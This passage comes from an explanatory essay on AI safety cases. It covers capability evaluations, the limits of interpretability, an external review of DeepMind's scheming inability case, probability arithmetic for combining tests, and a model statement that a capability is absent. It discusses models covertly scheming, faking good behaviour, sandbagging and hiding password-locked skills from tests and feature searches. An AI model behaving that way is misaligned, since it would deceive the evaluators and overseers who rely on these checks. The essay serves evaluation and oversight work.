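Since a red team will always miss something, Clymer and colleagues want the developer to demonstrate a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the task. Suppose the laboratory planner gets 60 percent of five-step plans right. A 40-step plan is eight times as long, so if the steps are equally hard and independent, the planner would get 0.6⁸, or 1.7 percent, of those right. That is below a 2 percent threshold, but if the planner improved to 80 percent on five-step plans, it would get 17 percent of 40-step plans right. A developer who reported only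 the failures on long plans would conceal how little the model had to improve to cross the threshold.

### Where interpretability fits

Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen kinds of argument on practicality, maximum strength and scalability, meaning how capable a system can be before the argument stops applying. Tests for dangerous capabilities rated well on practicality and strength but poorly on scalability. A system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a large economy would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities, so the argument that it lacks them would no longer hold.

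Clymer and colleagues rated interpretability in nearly the opposite way. They judged that using it to monitor a model's reasoning could be strong in principle and apply to very powerful systems, but that its practicality was only weak to moderate. Practicality described how close an argument was to being usable, with "weak" meaning that it needed research breakthroughs and "moderate" that it needed steady progress of a kind already under way. They gave the same practicality rating to a second use, showing that a model isn't faking good behaviour, but rated its strength as moderate at most.

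Neither use is an inability argument. In the first, software watches the activations and shuts the model down if it starts to plan a weapon, so the software has to recognise dangerous reasoning when it occurs. To support a claim of absence, an auditor has to show that the reasoning can't occur on any input within the budget, including inputs nobody has tried. That is much harder, so the rating of "strong in principle" doesn't carry over to claims of absence.

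Since 2024, internal methods have become more practical for revealing what models can do and how they misbehave. Reference-grafting unlocked hidden abilities, and Anthropic's edit to Claude Sonnet 4.5 exposed misbehaviour that its tests had missed. That edit resembles an experiment Clymer and colleagues had proposed, in which researchers strengthen a model's internal belief that it is safe to misbehave and watch what it does.

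The 2024 rating still looks right for evidence that something is absent, and that evidence looks closer to weak than to moderate. Clymer and colleagues worried that the tools might be too coarse to detect dangerous reasoning. A dictionary with latents for only 60 percent of London's boroughs has this problem. Two leading interpretability teams have since moved away from trying to account for whole networks. Developers can test their tools as Clymer and colleagues suggest, by fine-tuning a copy of the model to evade them.

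### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming rather than biology, arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after working on the case about one day a week for three months.

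The company's argument had two steps:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the best humans and basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

If both are true, the conclusion follows, and the company doesn't have to prove that the model has good intentions. The reviewers praised the clear structure and the decision to publish the evaluations. Most of their objections were about what the words meant and whether the evidence supported each step.

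The published case didn't define "severe harm". Elsewhere, Google DeepMind had described it as harm to humanity on a significant scale and left society to decide the exact threshold. The reviewers had to define it themselves as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. The case also didn't specify whether "the model" included tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. A model that a few researchers use under supervision could do much less damage than one with access to Search, Android and Chrome, so without knowing the scope of deployment, nobody could tell how strong the evidence had to be.

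For the first step, Google DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would need to match the stealth of the most skilled humans to sabotage it. Barrett and colleagues call this an intuitive analogy and answer it with two accidents that required no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad software release sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes.

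CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both incidents were mistakes, and the safety case was about deliberate harm, so they don't establish that a clumsy schemer would succeed. But they show that one change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage, which is enough to return the burden of proof to the developer.

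The second step rested on proxy tasks. For each result, the reviewers asked whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They judged that the stealth tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human stealth on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth it would need in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. The proxy results are weaker evidence about real use because the tests were narrow and overlapped more than their number suggested, and because there was no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging.

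The case also did not specify what would invalidate it. Google DeepMind sets early-warning thresholds below its danger levels and assumes that if a model stays under them, models developed before the next scheduled tests won't reach the danger levels either. The reviewers object that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also make a product more useful, so the company is working to increase the abilities whose absence the case depends on. The reviewers want a safety case to specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

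These standards apply to a case that supports a release. Barrett and colleagues couldn't establish whether Google DeepMind had used this one to support a release or meant it as research. An exploratory paper can reasonably omit an expiry date. The reviewers also regard the gaps as typical of the field.

One of their broader objections is that the tests observed behaviour on specific tasks, while the claim was that the model lacked an internal capability. They doubt that testing a model only from outside can ever justify a high-stakes release. This doubt could support the use of interpretability, but they also call for evidence about how the company develops and oversees the model, which regulators of aircraft and medical devices already expect.

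Clymer and colleagues recommend making such attacks routine. Independent experts would write a "risk case" against the system, and regulators would read it alongside the developer's safety case. The idea comes partly from an inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. The inquiry criticised safety cases for directing attention away from possible failures.

### Combining tests with a feature search

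Barrett and colleagues gave no numerical likelihoods because the numbers would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. An invented example shows how much the overlap can matter.

Suppose that before testing there is a 20 percent chance that the laboratory planner has a dangerous capability. If it does, there is a 10 percent chance that it hides the capability, in which case the behavioural tests always miss it. Otherwise they catch it 90 percent of the time. There are no false alarms. A capable model then passes the tests with probability

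0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19,

and the chance that a model which passed has the capability is

(0.2 × 0.19) / (0.2 × 0.19 + 0.8) = 4.5 percent.

Auditors now search a feature dictionary and find nothing. The table shows two possibilities, again without false alarms.

| Evidence | Chance that a capable model gets through | Remaining chance of the capability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% |
| Clean behavioural tests | 19% | 4.5% |
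| Clean tests, then a search that catches 60% of what the tests missed | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| Clean tests, then a search that misses the same cases as the tests | 19% | 4.5% |

Whether 4.5 or 1.9 percent is low enough depends on how likely the capability would be to lead to a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe during the deployment period as a possible limit. Staying under that limit would require the chance that the capability leads to a catastrophe to be below about 2 percent with the 4.5 percent figure, or below about 5 percent with the 1.9 percent figure.

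Which row applies depends on how often the search detects capable models that the behavioural tests missed. The search's overall detection rate isn't enough to determine this. In this example, the tests catch 81 percent of capable models. A search that also catches 81 percent could be catching the same models, in which case its empty result would add nothing.

Inspecting a network's internals can easily miss the same dangers as testing its output. For example, both methods can miss a password-locked skill. The same team may also have listed both the test problems and the features to search for, in which case any danger the team didn't think of is missing from both lists.

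The developer therefore has to show independence by experiment. It could run a blind recall test on copies of the planner, mixing some that have the capability but pass the behavioural tests with others that lack it. If the search finds the capability in 12 of 20 capable copies, its true detection rate could be as low as 39 percent at 95 percent confidence. The remaining chance would then be 2.8 percent rather than 1.9 percent. Even the higher figure assumes that the copies hide the capability much as a real model would.

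More behavioural testing would help only up to a point. Even if the tests caught every capable model that performs openly, there would still be a 2.4 percent chance that the model has the capability and is hiding it. The 10 percent chance that a capable model hides is a guess. If it were 50 percent, there would be a 12 percent chance that the model has the capability after the same clean tests.

### How Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2

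Developers don't usually express such judgements as a single probability. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. In June it had put Mythos 5 below CB-2 even though it thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic no longer makes an inability argument for known weapons, which CB-1 covers. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 and released the public version with biological safeguards, which amounts to a control argument.

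The main evidence Mowshowitz quotes for Mythos 5.2 is the exercise in which teams used the model on demanding scientific scenarios. By some measures, it helped much more than its predecessors. Reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take an estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In a scenario on rare earths, 14 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.

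The low feasibility scores suggested the opposite, and the highest-rated report came from a team that already had expertise in bacteriophages. Anthropic described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing literature that was only superficially relevant and exaggerating the novelty of small changes to existing work.

Feasibility is the right measure, since CB-2 depends on whether the model can stand in for a rare specialist, whose value lies partly in knowing which ideas will work. But the exercise was small. Even if all 16 participants in a scenario had written separate reports, 16 failures would rule out only success rates above about 17 percent. The 16-hour limit is also short compared with the months a well-resourced team could spend.

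Internal methods seem to have played little part in the biology judgement. All the evidence Mowshowitz quotes for that judgement comes from what people produced with the model or said about it. According to his outline of Anthropic's system card, the company examined the model's internals as part of its alignment assessment, which concerns how the model tends to behave.

Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict and thinks Anthropic's decisions of this kind are mostly good. But he calls them "ultimately a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data, sees modest improvement and makes an overall judgement. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now hold these models back, and his main doubt is whether this method will give advance warning.

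The doubt is reasonable, because better scaffolding, without any change to the weights, might fix poor judgement about which ideas are feasible. Steady, small improvements give little warning if the remaining obstacle can disappear all at once. In the misalignment section of its August *Risk Report*, Anthropic acknowledges a similar risk, that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

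That section is closer to a safety case. It sets out eight numbered claims, so a critic can challenge them one at a time. One of them is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. A comparable argument for CB-2 would need a claim about how far the feasibility scores could rise with better tools and scaffolding, and evidence for that claim.

### A model statement of absence

The statement below is for the laboratory planner, and all its figures are invented. The trials support a success rate below 1 percent, but the developer claims only that the rate is below 2 percent, to leave a margin for methods nobody tried. A reviewer should ask why the developer chose a factor of two, since whether that is enough is a matter of judgement. The developer reports the feature search but doesn't rely on it, because it did badly on the copies on which the other methods had failed.

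| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 2 percent of the planner's plans for procedures of the kinds in the restricted catalogue would work. |
| Scope | The claim covers version 4 of the weights, with web search and up to an hour of revision per plan, and without safeguards. The user is a competent technician. It doesn't cover other procedures, or users who supply a working protocol themselves. |
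| Budget | The claim applies to anyone who spends up to six weeks of expert time and $100,000 on computing, including fine-tuning on up to 500 expert plans. |
| Coverage | Evaluators tried ten elicitation methods and repeated each training run five times. They tested the best version of each method on 300 new, independent problems. No plan worked, which puts the rate for each method below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence. |
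| Recall | The methods recovered at least 90 percent of the hidden ability in all eleven ordinary locked copies. Developers built ten more copies to defeat those methods, and a blind feature search found the hidden skill in three. The search's true detection rate on such copies could be as low as 9 percent, so the claim doesn't rely on it. |
| Residual | The feature dictionaries cover 6 of 48 layers and leave 25 percent of the variance unexplained on laboratory text. In a copy that has the capability, running on the dictionary's reconstruction cut success on restricted procedures from 40 to 22 percent and barely affected ordinary ones, so part of the skill depends on what the dictionary leaves out. The tests could also have missed a skill hidden in a way that the locked copies don't imitate. |
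| Expiry | The claim lapses on 30 June 2027. It lapses earlier if the developer changes the weights or tools, if someone steals the weights, if a new method within the budget unlocks any of the ten resistant copies, or if a repeat of the tests no longer supports a rate below 1 percent. |
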